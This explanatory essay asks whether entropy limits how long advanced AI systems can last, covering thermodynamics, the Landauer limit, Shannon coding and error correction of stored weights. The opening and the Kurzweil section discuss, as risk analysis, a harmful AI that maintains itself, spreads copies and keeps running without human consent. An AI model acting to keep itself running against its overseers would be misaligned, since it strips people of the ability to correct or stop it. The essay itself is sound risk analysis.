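# Does entropy limit advanced AI systems, given that software does not wear out?

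## The argument and the three meanings of entropy

Entropy is a quantity in physics that measures, roughly, how disordered a system's matter and energy have become. The German physicist Rudolf Clausius named it in 1865. Under the second law of thermodynamics, entropy cannot decrease in an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings. Everyday processes such as ice melting, iron rusting and engines wearing seem to follow the same course. Some writers have applied the idea to artificial intelligence (AI) and concluded that an advanced AI system must also run down, or must eventually stop improving. Others reply that an AI system is software, and that software is a pattern of symbols with nothing in it to wear out.

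The answer matters to people who study catastrophic risks from AI because it affects how long a harmful system could persist and whether it would need human help to do so. If a law of nature makes AI systems break down, waiting offers some defence. If they break down only where upkeep fails, the danger depends largely on who does the upkeep. A system that relied on human technicians, power stations and chip factories could not destroy those people without cutting off its own supply, whereas one that ran its own industry could. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years. The paper counts such institutions as a possible existential risk if their goals are bad,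 but adds that the same stability might protect basic human rights.

### The two arguments

Stripped to its premises, the entropy argument goes as follows:

1. Everything ordered decays with time.
2. An AI system, however advanced, is something ordered.
3. So an AI system must decay, or at the least must stop improving.

A forum post, *Why entropy means you might not have to worry as much*, makes nearly this argument to reassure people who fear superintelligent AI. It argues that no AI can simulate an open system faster than the system itself runs, so it must use rules of thumb. Each prediction then carries some error, and a long enough chain of predictions becomes noise. The post concludes that a rival with less computing power may win by luck or better observation, and that no single AI stays on top.

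The post has changed the subject, because errors that accumulate in a forecast do not damage the system that made it. A weather model whose forecast for next month is worthless can take in new measurements tomorrow and forecast as well as it did today. Forecast errors also affect every competitor, including the weaker ones, and luck gives little reason to expect a weaker competitor to win.

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence makes a related but more cautious argument. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, Lawrence (2025) compares the promise of a superintelligence "singularity", a runaway process of self-improvement, with the promise of a car that needs no fuel. He connects physics to intelligence through Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so appears to lower entropy without doing work. One proposed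 solution to the puzzle is that the demon must eventually erase its records, and erasing information gives off heat. This gives decisions some connection to thermodynamic entropy, which Lawrence hopes to build on. He says the work is far from finished and may contain mathematical errors. Even a finished version would concern runaway improvement rather than the upkeep of an existing system, since a car that needs fuel still runs as long as someone fills the tank. There are also reasons to doubt the singularity that don't depend on entropy. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that the hypothesis rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth.

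The reply has premises of its own:

1. An algorithm, together with any stored numbers it uses, is a pattern of discrete symbols.
2. Anyone with suitable equipment can copy such a pattern exactly.
3. The copy does on a new machine what the original did on the old one.
4. So the algorithm can outlast any machine it runs on.

Finnveden and colleagues state this argument in its strongest form. They write that AGI systems would not age, and that copies in many places would protect them from accidents and assassination. They rely on redundancy to protect against small random errors. If an operator keeps several copies of the data, the chance that random local damage alters the majority of them falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. They say this requires the data to be discrete and the errors to be reasonably independent. A meteor that hits a computer, for example, damages all its bits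 together, so no way of encoding the data inside that computer would save it.

Engineers chose to make computers discrete, and they could choose differently. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, points out that digital computers use a lot of energy and require precise fabrication, but they can run exactly the same model on physically different machines, which makes the model "immortal", in his word. Analog hardware that exploited the quirks of its own components could use very little power, but whatever it had learned would be lost when the hardware failed. A newer device could only learn to imitate the older one's outputs, which is slow. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, argue that AGI may need this second, mortal kind of computation. If so, the reply's first premise is false for those systems. Finnveden and colleagues answer that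 almost all AI today runs on discrete numbers and that discrete computation can simulate analog computation to any desired precision. They seem right that such simulation is possible, but their answer leaves open how much energy it would take.

The reply's conclusion is also narrower than it first appears, because "any machine" means any particular machine. An algorithm that can leave each computer before that computer fails still needs another one to move to.

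### Three things called entropy

The argument is confusing partly because "entropy" has several meanings. *Detection, Classification and Prevalence of Self-Admitted Aging Debt* (2025), a study of ageing software, lists three: Clausius's disorder in physical systems, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty in messages (1948), and "software entropy", the disorder of programs that people keep changing. Shannon's measure is relevant to the debate about AI mainly because noise, or random damage to a message, makes its reader less sure of what the original was. A machine that has to last therefore faces thermodynamic entropy, the corruption of bits, and the figurative entropy of software, which programmers also call "rot". These problems have different causes, and fixing one does little to fix the others.

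The university textbook chapter *Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* opens with melting ice, the stock example of thermodynamic entropy. Heat flows from the drink into the ice until everything in the glass is at the same temperature. A freezer can make new ice without breaking the second law of thermodynamics because it is an open system, which takes in electricity and gives off more heat than it removes from the water. A data centre is also an open system, taking in electricity and releasing heat in warm air or water.

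Corruption is an unintended change to stored or processed bits caused by a physical fault. For example, a memory cell can leak its charge, turning a 0 into a 1 and changing one of the numbers in an AI model. If the computer has three copies, it can compare them and use the two that agree to correct the third. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong at a given bit, and the faults are independent, at least two of the three will be wrong about three times in a million. The restored bit is identical to the original, however old the data is.

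Rot can set in while every bit is intact. Take a payroll program that twenty years of hurried patches have tangled, so that a change to one tax rule breaks the holiday pay. No fault of physics did this. People edited the program, the rules around it changed, and the remedy is more human (or automated) work: rewriting, documentation, tests. The software engineer Fred Brooks called program maintenance "an entropy-increasing process" in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a remark that Fotinós and Cabral (2026), in *Software Entropy*, trace back to Lehman and Belady's studies of large operating systems. They think that the comparison has stayed largely a metaphor, and they try to make it exact. Their starting point is the set of all programs up to a given length that would pass a given collection of tests. If W is the number of such programs, then

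S = log W

is an upper bound on the software's entropy, in the sense of how uncertain one remains about the code when one knows only that it passes. Longer code with no new tests raises W. Each new test that is not redundant rules some programs out and lowers it, and if only one program can pass, W is 1 and S is zero.

Fotinós and Cabral acknowledge that code is not a closed system and that the growth of its entropy is therefore not a strict law. The formula also does not include time, so a program's entropy stays the same as long as nobody changes the program or its tests. Lehman's law of increasing complexity includes the exception "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it", and *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016), a survey of the measurements, finds that the law does not always hold even with this exception.

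Reducing one kind of entropy does not necessarily reduce the others. Cooling the server room does not untangle the payroll program's code, and perfect error correction would preserve that tangled code exactly. Running even a well-organized program still produces heat.

The claim that AI must stop improving sometimes takes an information-theoretic form, in which diversity *falls*. Diversity here is the chance that two random outputs differ, a measure closely related to Shannon entropy. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) consider a model whose outputs are the only training data for its successor. The best the successor can do is reproduce its predecessor's distribution of outputs, so nothing in the loop drives improvement. Finite samples also reduce diversity, because rare outputs drop out by chance.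 In the simplest case, where each generation copies the frequencies in N samples from the last, each step removes on average a fraction 1/N of the remaining diversity. With N at 100, a little over a third is left on average after a hundred generations.

Zenil and colleagues call the idea of a universal, fixed loss of entropy per generation too strong. The damage comes from training a model on its own output without outside correction. A laboratory measurement, a proof checker or the rules of chess can provide that correction, even if the model generates nearly all of its own training material. They show that, ignoring sampling noise, the share of outside data in each update can shrink towards zero (a half, a third, a quarter and so on) and the model will still converge to the outside distribution, because the sum of those fractions grows without bound. The freezer is only an analogy, but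 it is useful because in both cases the gloomy result holds only when nothing comes in from outside.

### What in an AI system can wear

"The AI" is as loose a term as "entropy". It may refer to the program, the weights (the stored numbers a model acquires in training), a running process, or the underlying hardware.

| Part | What it is | Can it wear? | What else can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | The instructions for running the model | No | Corruption or loss of a stored copy; rot |
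| Weights | The numbers that hold what the model has learned | No | Corruption or loss of a stored copy |
| Running process | The program in execution, with the weights loaded and a working memory of its own | No | Power failure, crashes, corruption in mid-calculation, drift |
| Hardware | Chips, memory, disks, cooling and power equipment | Yes | Accidents, lack of electricity or spare parts |

Reliability engineers have long made the same distinction. Software "does not fatigue, wear out, or burn out" (Schneidewind, 2004), whereas hardware does. Worn hardware can still corrupt a copy of a program or weights, or make it unavailable, and the remedy is to use another copy on another device.

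Unlike the other entries in the table, the running process is an activity. It stops when the power fails, and an operator can restart it from the stored program and weights, but anything held only in working memory is lost. The running process can also drift, meaning that its behaviour or goals change through learning or accumulated context while every bit remains correct. Neither spare chips nor error correction would detect that change.

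### Kurzweil's condition

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave an early, conditional version of the reply in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He imagined a "mind file", a complete digital record of what is in a person's brain. The mind now dies with the brain, but Kurzweil argued that a mind file could outlast its hardware, just as people keep their documents when they buy a new computer.

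Kurzweil had, however, been trying to preserve his late father's papers and recordings along with his own, and the digital part of the collection gave him the most trouble. Reading an old disk required the right drive, operating system and application, which is a problem of rot, and the magnetic data had probably decayed in the meantime, which is corruption. He concluded that "Information lasts only so long as someone cares about it," a line that the engineering-ethics post *Thoughts on the Passing of a Zip Drive* (2008) quotes from the book. He still held this view in a 2008 interview with Ian Lamont. According to Lamont's *Ray Kurzweil on long-term document storage and the genealogy connection*, Kurzweil said that a digital version of a person could be immortal, but that software does not last long unless someone keeps moving it to new formats. He thought common standards would help for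 a while, but he saw no technical solution.

*Thoughts on the Passing of a Zip Drive* objects that care alone is not enough, because whoever cares must also have the space, money and labour for each move. With that amendment the condition looks sound, but it does not specify who has to care. Kurzweil told Lamont that people have to maintain themselves as biological beings and would face the same task as non-biological ones, so he expected digital minds to maintain themselves. This is a concern with a harmful AI system, which might keep itself running even if no person wanted it to.

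### What "limit" can mean

Entropy might limit AI by making something impossible, by requiring a continuing supply of resources, or by setting a date when it must end. Much of the entropy argument's persuasiveness comes from shifting between these meanings. Repair takes resources, and usable energy will eventually run out, but the argument wrongly infers from these facts that an AI system cannot last.

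No engineering can make a car run without fuel, and the "must" in the argument's conclusion is meant to say that AI's decay is unavoidable in the same strict sense. But Kurzweil's condition, like the freezer's electricity and the work in Lehman's law, is a form of continuing upkeep. Upkeep may be too small to notice or large enough to ruin whoever is responsible for it, so somebody has to measure it part by part, and even extensive evidence that it is demanding would not show that it is impossible.

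Finnveden and colleagues identify one time limit that follows from the second law itself, which is that accessible resources will eventually run out. They list this with alien civilisations and physical disruptions of the whole universe among the few things that could stop a dominant and well-defended AI institution. The Sun's expansion would end life on Earth much sooner, in a few billion years, but they think such an institution could have moved into space by then. These limits are real, but they come too late to help people who need a harmful system to stop within their own lifetimes.

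## What the second law demands of a computer

The entropy argument's first premise, that everything ordered decays with time, is a loose version of the second law of thermodynamics. The law requires only that the thermodynamic entropy, S, of an isolated system never fall. Computers in use are not isolated, but one sealed in a perfectly insulated box would largely fit the premise. Its battery would run flat, its parts would settle at one temperature, and after a very long time its stored data would degrade.

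### Isolated and open systems

For an open system the second law becomes a balance:

change in S = entropy flowing in − entropy flowing out + entropy produced inside

Only the last term has a fixed sign, since a system cannot produce negative entropy. The flows in and out can be any size, so S can hold steady or fall if enough entropy leaves. For example, a server that draws 1,000 watts in a room at 300 kelvin (27 °C) takes in almost no entropy with its electricity. It turns all of that electricity into heat, and heat Q leaving at temperature T carries off entropy Q/T, here about 3.3 joules per kelvin every second. As long as the cooling keeps up, the server's own entropy need not rise. If someone blocks the vents, the server warms until it shuts down or fails.

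Living things use food to keep the same kind of balance. The physicist Freeman Dyson estimated in *Time Without End* (1979) that a person gives off about 200 watts of heat, which carries some 10²³ bits of entropy into the surroundings every second. Each person still ages and dies, but the lineage continues. Bacteria alive today descend through an unbroken chain of cell divisions from ancestors that lived more than three billion years ago. Every generation took in energy, built new cells and copied its DNA into them, much as an operator moves a program from an old computer to a new one.

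The comparison is limited because lineages last by changing. Natural selection keeps whichever copies work, and a modern bacterium's DNA is very different from its distant ancestor's. Lineages therefore show that something ordered can last for billions of years in an open system, but not that it can stay the same for that long. To stay the same, a system also needs error correction.

The second law permits repairs but does not cause them. A server with power and cooling will still stop eventually if its owner never replaces a fan, because electricity does not mend a worn bearing. When a repair restores order, the law requires entropy to rise elsewhere by at least as much as it falls in the thing repaired. Physicists can calculate this minimum increase exactly for stored information.

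### The price of erasing a bit

The price is the Landauer limit, named after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, derive it from the second law and the conservation of energy. For a single bit the derivation goes as follows:

1. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and so an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.
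2. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. It then has one possible state and no entropy.
3. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain that much entropy by absorbing heat of at least kT ln 2.
5. Energy is conserved, so whoever erases the bit must supply at least kT ln 2 as work.

At 300 kelvin, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each random bit erased. If the machine holds a second copy of a bit, it can use that copy to reset the first without having to dissipate this energy, because no information is lost.

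Correcting an error is a kind of erasure. Suppose a stored 0 may have flipped to 1. Before the correction the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 either way, so two possible histories lead to the same result. A machine can postpone the erasure by swapping the faulty bit for a fresh zero from spare memory. The spare memory then holds a record of the error, which the machine has to wipe before using that memory again. Bennett and his co-authors picture the spare memory as a blank tape that slowly fills with errors. Whatever the method of correction, the machine releases the heat when it clears the tape.

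The heat that the second law requires is extremely small. A terabyte of weights is 8 × 10¹² bits, and erasing all of them at 300 kelvin releases at least 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ joules. A machine that refreshed every one of those bits once a second for a year would release at least 0.73 joules, about the energy needed to lift a small apple 70 centimetres. The true minimum is lower still, because a bit that is almost certainly right has very little entropy to remove. If one bit in a million has flipped since the last check, the entropy is about 0.00002 bits for each bit stored, and the minimum heat falls in the same proportion.

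Real hardware uses far more energy. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, draws up to 700 watts and performs at most about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Each operation therefore uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, some 240 million times the Landauer limit for one bit, and the whole chip uses 0.73 joules in about a millisecond. Newer chips are more efficient but still use far more energy than the limit.

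That ratio does not measure waste, because one arithmetic operation is not one bit erasure. To multiply two 16-bit numbers, a chip sends signals through a large number of logic gates, many of which discard information. Each change of signal charges or discharges a wire holding far more energy than kT ln 2. The chip also uses energy to fetch the numbers from memory. In principle, though, a circuit that kept both inputs alongside the answer could multiply them without erasing anything. The number of erasures per operation therefore depends on the circuit, so there is no single Landauer limit for an AI calculation. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats limits on this scale as conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware.

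### Computing without erasing

An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and once the inputs are gone, nobody can tell which. Reversible computing avoids losing this information by keeping enough of it to run every step backwards. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) describes a general method in which the machine saves each intermediate result, copies out the final answer, and then retraces its steps until its memory is back in its starting state. In principle, the machine has to dissipate energy only to set the inputs and write the output. The method needs extra memory and roughly twice as many steps.

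So the Landauer limit sets a minimum on the energy a computer uses for upkeep, though not for computation itself. Even a reversible machine makes errors and has to erase the records of them. Designers can make errors rare by raising the energy barrier between 0 and 1. Sandberg and his co-authors give the chance that heat flips a bit as proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. This factor is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ when E is 40 times kT, and doubling the barrier squares it. But it never reaches zero, and at very low temperatures bits tunneling through the barrier become the main source of errors.

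According to Bennett and colleagues, running a reversible computation at a finite speed also produces entropy through a sort of friction, and the amount per step is inversely proportional to the time the step takes. Slower steps have less friction but leave more time for errors. If a step lasting τ produces a/τ of entropy through friction and bτ through error correction, the total is smallest when τ = √(a/b), and even then it is 2√(ab).

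A system that keeps learning must also use energy to erase memory. Krauss and Starkman point out in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that anything with a finite memory must eventually clear some of it to take in new observations or begin new calculations. A reversible computer could move the same data back and forth using almost no energy, but they would not call that life, and it would not be much use as an AI system.

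### Thermodynamic arguments against superintelligence

Thermodynamics might limit how long an AI system lasts, how fast it computes or how far it can improve. Writers who use entropy to argue against superintelligence have mostly focused on improvement, and those arguments do not address how long an existing system can last.

Neil Lawrence published a comparison between superintelligence and perpetual motion in November 2025. The mathematics behind it is in *The Inaccessible Game* (2025), which describes an abstract system that exchanges no information with any observer. The system changes in whatever way most steeply raises the joint entropy of its parts, H, while the sum of the parts' separate entropies stays fixed at C. The difference, I = C − H, measures how strongly the parts are correlated. Two fair coins that always land the same way up have one bit of entropy each, so C is 2, but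 only one bit jointly, so H and I are both 1. As the link between the coins loosens, H rises to 2 and I falls to zero. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, Lawrence reports that dynamics of this kind lead to an equivalence between energy and information, and from there to a counterpart of Landauer's principle.

One gap he acknowledged was the starting state. The rules suggest that the game begins with H at zero and C above zero. Ordinary probabilities do not allow this, because if the state of the whole is certain, so is the state of every part. Quantum states do allow it, and *The Origin of the Inaccessible Game* (2026) reworks the game in their mathematics.

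A larger difference between the game and AI is that the game is assumed to be isolated. A perpetual motion machine is impossible because it is supposed to run with nothing coming in, whereas AI developers bring in electricity, chips and fresh data, and an AI system improving itself could do the same. For the comparison to hold, someone would have to show that improvement needs an input that these do not provide. Until then it is an analogy, and possibly a good one for the most extravagant promises.

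*Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, a LessWrong forum post by hippke, uses the Landauer limit directly. The post assumes that reversible computing is impractical, so every operation must use some minimum amount of energy. It also assumes that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, because work never divides perfectly among processors, and that better algorithms will eventually run out. Hippke gives the first assumption a probability of 90% and the second about 80%. If they hold, a machine might need ten times the power to gain a few points of intelligence, and exponential improvement would probably break down before a singularity.

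The post's weakest premise is its price for computation. One commenter takes the figure to be 1 euro per 10²² operations and objects that it reflects current technology, while the argument needs a physical limit. The arithmetic supports the objection. If electricity costs 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, a euro buys 18 million joules, or about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules for each operation. That is about 600,000 times the Landauer limit for one bit, and about 400 times less than an H100 uses per operation. So even at the post's price, chips have a lot of room to improve.

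The conclusion also goes further than the premises. Another commenter points out that the premises imply only that growth stops somewhere, and that ten doublings beyond human intelligence would in practice be a singularity. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level thought at that power. The same commenter claims that a computer 10,000 times less efficient than the brain would still cost less to run than the minimum wage in many countries. But that computer would draw 200 kilowatts, which at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour costs 20 dollars an hour, more than most minimum wages. A computer 1,000 times less efficient than the brain would cost 2 dollars an hour, which is below the minimum wage in many places.

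The assumption about diminishing returns is harder to judge. A third commenter notes that scores on language tests rise more slowly than model size, but usefulness may not rise at the same rate as test scores. Gorillas have 56% as many neurons in the cortex as humans do, yet humans are more than twice as useful. A system no cleverer than a person would also matter a great deal if it ran a thousand times faster.

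The thread then turns to the energy needed to produce intelligence. One commenter observes that a brilliant 20-year-old's brain has used only about 3 megawatt-hours since birth. Hippke answers that the brain did not start from nothing, because evolution had already packed some 700 megabytes of information into human DNA. The counterargument is that writing 700 megabytes at the physical minimum would take about 6 picojoules. Both sides have a point, because storing a good starting design takes almost no energy, but finding one took evolution an enormous amount. The Landauer limit can't be used to estimate how much of that search an engineer could skip.

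*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) turns the same physics into a cap on speed. A facility drawing power P loses some of it in conversion and spends more on cooling. If a fraction η survives conversion, and the cooling plant removes c joules of heat for each joule it uses, the power left for computing is at most

P × η × c / (1 + c)

Dividing this by kT ln 2 gives the largest possible number of bit erasures per second. With P at one gigawatt, η at 0.9 and c at 4, the computers get 720 megawatts, enough for 2.5 × 10²⁹ erasures a second at 300 kelvin. The framework uses this figure to bound the rate of self-improvement, and the bound is sound for a machine that computes by erasing. But current computers run far below it, and the operator can raise it by adding power stations. A machine at the limit could keep working at that rate for as long as it had power. Other researchers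 are looking for similar limits on particular kinds of computation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites lower bounds on the energy cost of algorithmic intelligence (Perrier, 2025) and work by Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2020) on the heat that Turing machines must give off.

The philosopher Barry Smith and the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe draw a much stronger conclusion, that machine intelligence is impossible. A press release from Smith's university, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (University at Buffalo, 2022), also likens the obstacles to AGI to the impossibility of building a perpetual motion machine. In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021), Landgrebe and Smith say they approach the question through thermodynamics and mathematics, but their argument does not involve heat or wear. They mention in a footnote that phones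 and laptops dissipate energy and set this aside as mostly irrelevant.

They take from thermodynamics the idea of a complex system, such as the weather, an animal or a crowded street. New elements can appear in such a system, its behaviour depends on its surroundings, and it is non-ergodic, which means roughly that its past is not a reliable sample of its future. A computer can only run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. They conclude that, since nobody can build an adequate model of a complex system, no machine will cope with the open world as well as even an insect does.

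Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth each round by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, but a single player who keeps playing loses about 5% a round in the long run, because √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.95. The average therefore predicts an individual player's result poorly. They connect this with machine learning, where a good score on past data guarantees good performance only if future data come from the same distribution.

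The gamble also weakens the argument, because it is non-ergodic and yet one line of algebra describes it completely. Non-ergodicity alone therefore does not make a process impossible to model. The authors grant that the gamble is simpler than real complex systems, so their case rests on the claim that real systems are too irregular to learn from. Losing a guarantee of success does not prove that a machine must fail, and a machine can keep observing and correct itself as conditions change. In 2021 the authors used a self-driving car in dense San Francisco traffic as an example of an agent in a situation that nobody can model. Driverless taxis have carried paying passengers there since 2022, without a complete model of the street and with human help in some difficult cases.

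*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) similarly objects that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that AGI is impossible in practice with present mathematics, and that a machine may not need a perfect model. The human brain seems to support this. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who hold that the brain responds well to new situations without preparation, so at least one physical system does this without a full mathematical model of its surroundings. They reply that nobody could ever obtain the data to simulate a brain, with its roughly 10²⁶ particles, and that even an exact simulation would not predict an open environment. The first point is a serious practical obstacle to copying a brain particle by particle. The second requires the simulation to predict an open environment, which nobody requires of a brain.

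This argument concerns what machines can learn to do. Landgrebe and Smith describe it as "a claim about the availability of models" and say that it does not concern speed or hardware. If they are right, it applies equally to new and old machines.

### When usable energy runs out

The second law does eventually threaten persistence, because an open system needs a source of usable energy and somewhere colder to put its heat. In 1979, Dyson asked whether life could continue forever on a finite store of energy in an expanding, cooling universe. He assumed that a living thing could in principle have a colder copy, with all its processes, including thought, running at a speed proportional to its temperature. The copy's power use would fall with the square of the temperature, so it could do more thinking per joule.

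But cold creatures have trouble getting rid of heat. The maximum power a body can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, so below a certain point even a slow creature overheats. Dyson proposed that the creature hibernate and keep radiating heat while it sleeps. If its temperature and the fraction of time it spends awake both fall as t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe, the time it experiences grows without limit, as t^(1/4). Its average power use falls as t^(−9/8), fast enough that it uses a finite amount of energy over all future time. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity would need 6 × 10³⁰ joules in total, which the Sun gives off in a few hours.

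Dyson's scheme works only if the universe keeps cooling towards absolute zero. Astronomers have since found that cosmic expansion is accelerating. Krauss and Starkman show that if this continues, space will keep a faint background radiation at a constant temperature, and nothing can run colder than that without a refrigerator, which itself uses energy. Each moment of experience therefore requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only a finite number of moments. They argue that hibernation would fail even without the acceleration, because the sleeper needs an alarm clock and every alarm clock eventually breaks. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) agrees that Dyson's scheme fails under continued acceleration, but reports his later reply that analog computers could rescue the core of the argument.

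Sandberg and his co-authors accept that the total is finite and ask when a civilisation should use its energy. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, and they calculate that the background will fall to a minimum of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in 1.4 trillion years. A joule would then allow some 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does today. They suggest that advanced aliens may be "aestivating", sleeping through the warm early universe, which would explain why nobody has seen them. In one of their scenarios, a civilisation spread across a supercluster of galaxies runs on 10¹⁰ watts, the output of a large present-day power plant, for 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years and performs 10⁹³ erasures.

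Bennett and his co-authors reply that waiting gains nothing until very late. In their reading, Sandberg and colleagues assume that a civilisation's stores can supply work but cannot absorb entropy, which leaves the cosmic background as the only place to dump it. The universe today is full of hot and cold bodies. An engine running on the difference between two of them can power erasures and put the entropy into the colder one, until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits that a store can erase in this way is

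(S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

where S is its present entropy and S_max the most it could hold with the same energy. The temperature of the background does not appear in the formula. A civilisation has a reason to wait only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference. Until then, the falling background temperature is one more reason to seize as much matter as possible, including matter that is already cold and inert.

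This correction seems right for the universe as it is now, though those who proposed it doubt that their simple model holds in the very distant future. The dispute is about when to use the energy, and both sides treat the supply as finite. Krauss and Starkman estimate that the resulting limits would let a civilisation last 10⁵⁰ years or more, by which time the death of stars and perhaps the decay of matter will have become more pressing. Refreshing a terabyte of weights every second for the roughly five billion years the Sun has left, at room temperature and at the Landauer limit, would take about 1,000 kilowatt-hours, which many households use in a few months.

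## How stored weights are kept exact

Refreshing a terabyte of weights takes very little energy in principle, but somebody still has to do it and check that it worked. A terabyte holds 500 billion weights of 16 bits each, and the harm from one corrupted bit depends on its place in the number. In bfloat16, a format that many AI models use, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, which hardly affects the model's behavior. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent instead changes the weight to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can turn everything the model calculates from it into nonsense. Because operators can't predict which bits will flip, they have to keep all of them exact.

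### Finding and repairing damage

The operator first needs to detect damage. A checksum is a short number calculated from every bit in a file. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 256 bits, however long the file is. The operator records the checksum while the file is good and calculates it again later. Random damage would leave the checksum unchanged with a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or 1 in 10⁷⁷, so a matching checksum is very strong evidence that nothing has changed. The operator can't tell from a mismatch which bit is wrong.

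To find the bit, the operator needs an error-correcting code, which stores extra bits in a pattern that reveals where an error is. The mathematician Richard Hamming published a simple one in 1950. It stores four data bits in seven positions. The data go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits. Each check bit covers a group of four positions and takes whichever value makes the number of 1s in its group even. The data 1011 become 0110011. Suppose that position 6 then flips:

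| Check bit | Positions in its group | As written | After the flip | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | Even |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | Odd |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | Odd |

Checks 2 and 4 fail, and 2 + 4 = 6 gives the position of the error, so the machine flips bit 6 back. This code stores 1.75 bits for each data bit, while keeping three copies stores 3, and both can repair any single flip. Longer blocks need fewer check bits per data bit. A common design for server memory adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data.

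If two of the seven bits flip, however, the failed checks point to a third bit that was correct, and the repair introduces a third error. Someone therefore has to read the file regularly, correct any single errors and write the corrected version back before a second error occurs in the same seven bits. Engineers call this scrubbing. The checksum is still useful because it detects incorrect repairs.

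None of this helps if the whole machine burns, so the operator also needs copies elsewhere. With three complete copies in three cities, the data survives the loss of any two. A code that works across sites, instead of within one machine, can survive more losses with less storage. For example, an operator can cut a file into ten pieces and calculate four more, so that any ten of the fourteen can rebuild it. If each piece is stored at a different site, the total storage is 1.4 times the size of the file, and the file survives the loss of any four sites.

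Every disk wears out, so the operator has to move the weights file to a new one every few years. At 200 megabytes a second, copying a terabyte takes under an hour and a half. The operator should erase the old disk only after writing the new copy, reading it back, and confirming that its checksum matches the recorded one. Copied this way, the file is as good after a thousand moves as it was at the start.

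### What Shannon's theorem guarantees

Keeping more and more copies makes errors rarer, but it seems to imply that near-perfect safety needs a near-infinite amount of storage. Shannon proved in 1948 that it does not. His noisy-channel theorem applies to any channel that carries a message through noise. A disk counts as one, because it carries a message from the day of writing to the day of reading. Each channel has a capacity, C, which is the most useful information that each stored bit can carry. If every bit flips independently with probability p, then

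C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If the operator stores fewer than C useful bits per stored bit, some code can make the chance of any error in the message as small as the operator likes. If 1% of the bits flip between writing and reading, C is about 0.92, so roughly 9% more storage is enough in principle. If 11% flip, C is about one half, so the file has to double in length. If 50% flip, the bits read back carry no information about what was written, so C is zero and no code works.

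*AGI and Lock-in* relies on this theorem to claim that engineers can virtually eliminate small-scale errors. According to the paper, the message must be long enough and the errors must be close to independent, so that each stored bit is affected by at most a limited stretch of the bits before it. The theorem does not supply the code, but the best current codes come close to the limit.

Over very long storage, a fixed scheme will eventually fail, because the operator can make the chance of error as small as they like but not zero. The guarantee also covers only a single interval between writing and reading, at a given noise level. The longer that interval, the more bits flip and the lower C falls. Scrubbing limits this by regularly reading, correcting and rewriting the file, so that each interval is short.

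### A billion years of daily votes

*AGI and Lock-in* refers readers to Finnveden's calculation of how much extra storage it would take to keep data intact for a billion years. He starts from a rough failure rate for computer memory, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day, which came from a programmers' forum. He expects that storage built for stability could do much better.

In his scheme a machine stores each bit N times and resets all N to the majority value once a day. With three copies, corruption needs two flips in the same group on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the daily chance is about 3p², where p is now the daily flip rate. With five copies it takes three flips, and there are ten ways to choose them, which gives 10p³. Finnveden applied these formulas to a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) over a billion years. They are just as easy to apply to a terabyte of weights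 over a thousand:

| Copies of each bit | Daily chance that the majority is wrong | Expected corrupted bits in a terabyte after 1,000 years | Expected corrupted bits in a petabyte after a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 44 million | 4 × 10¹⁵ (half of all the bits) |
| 3 | 7 × 10⁻²² | 0.002 | 2 million |
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻³² | 10⁻¹³ | 0.0001 |

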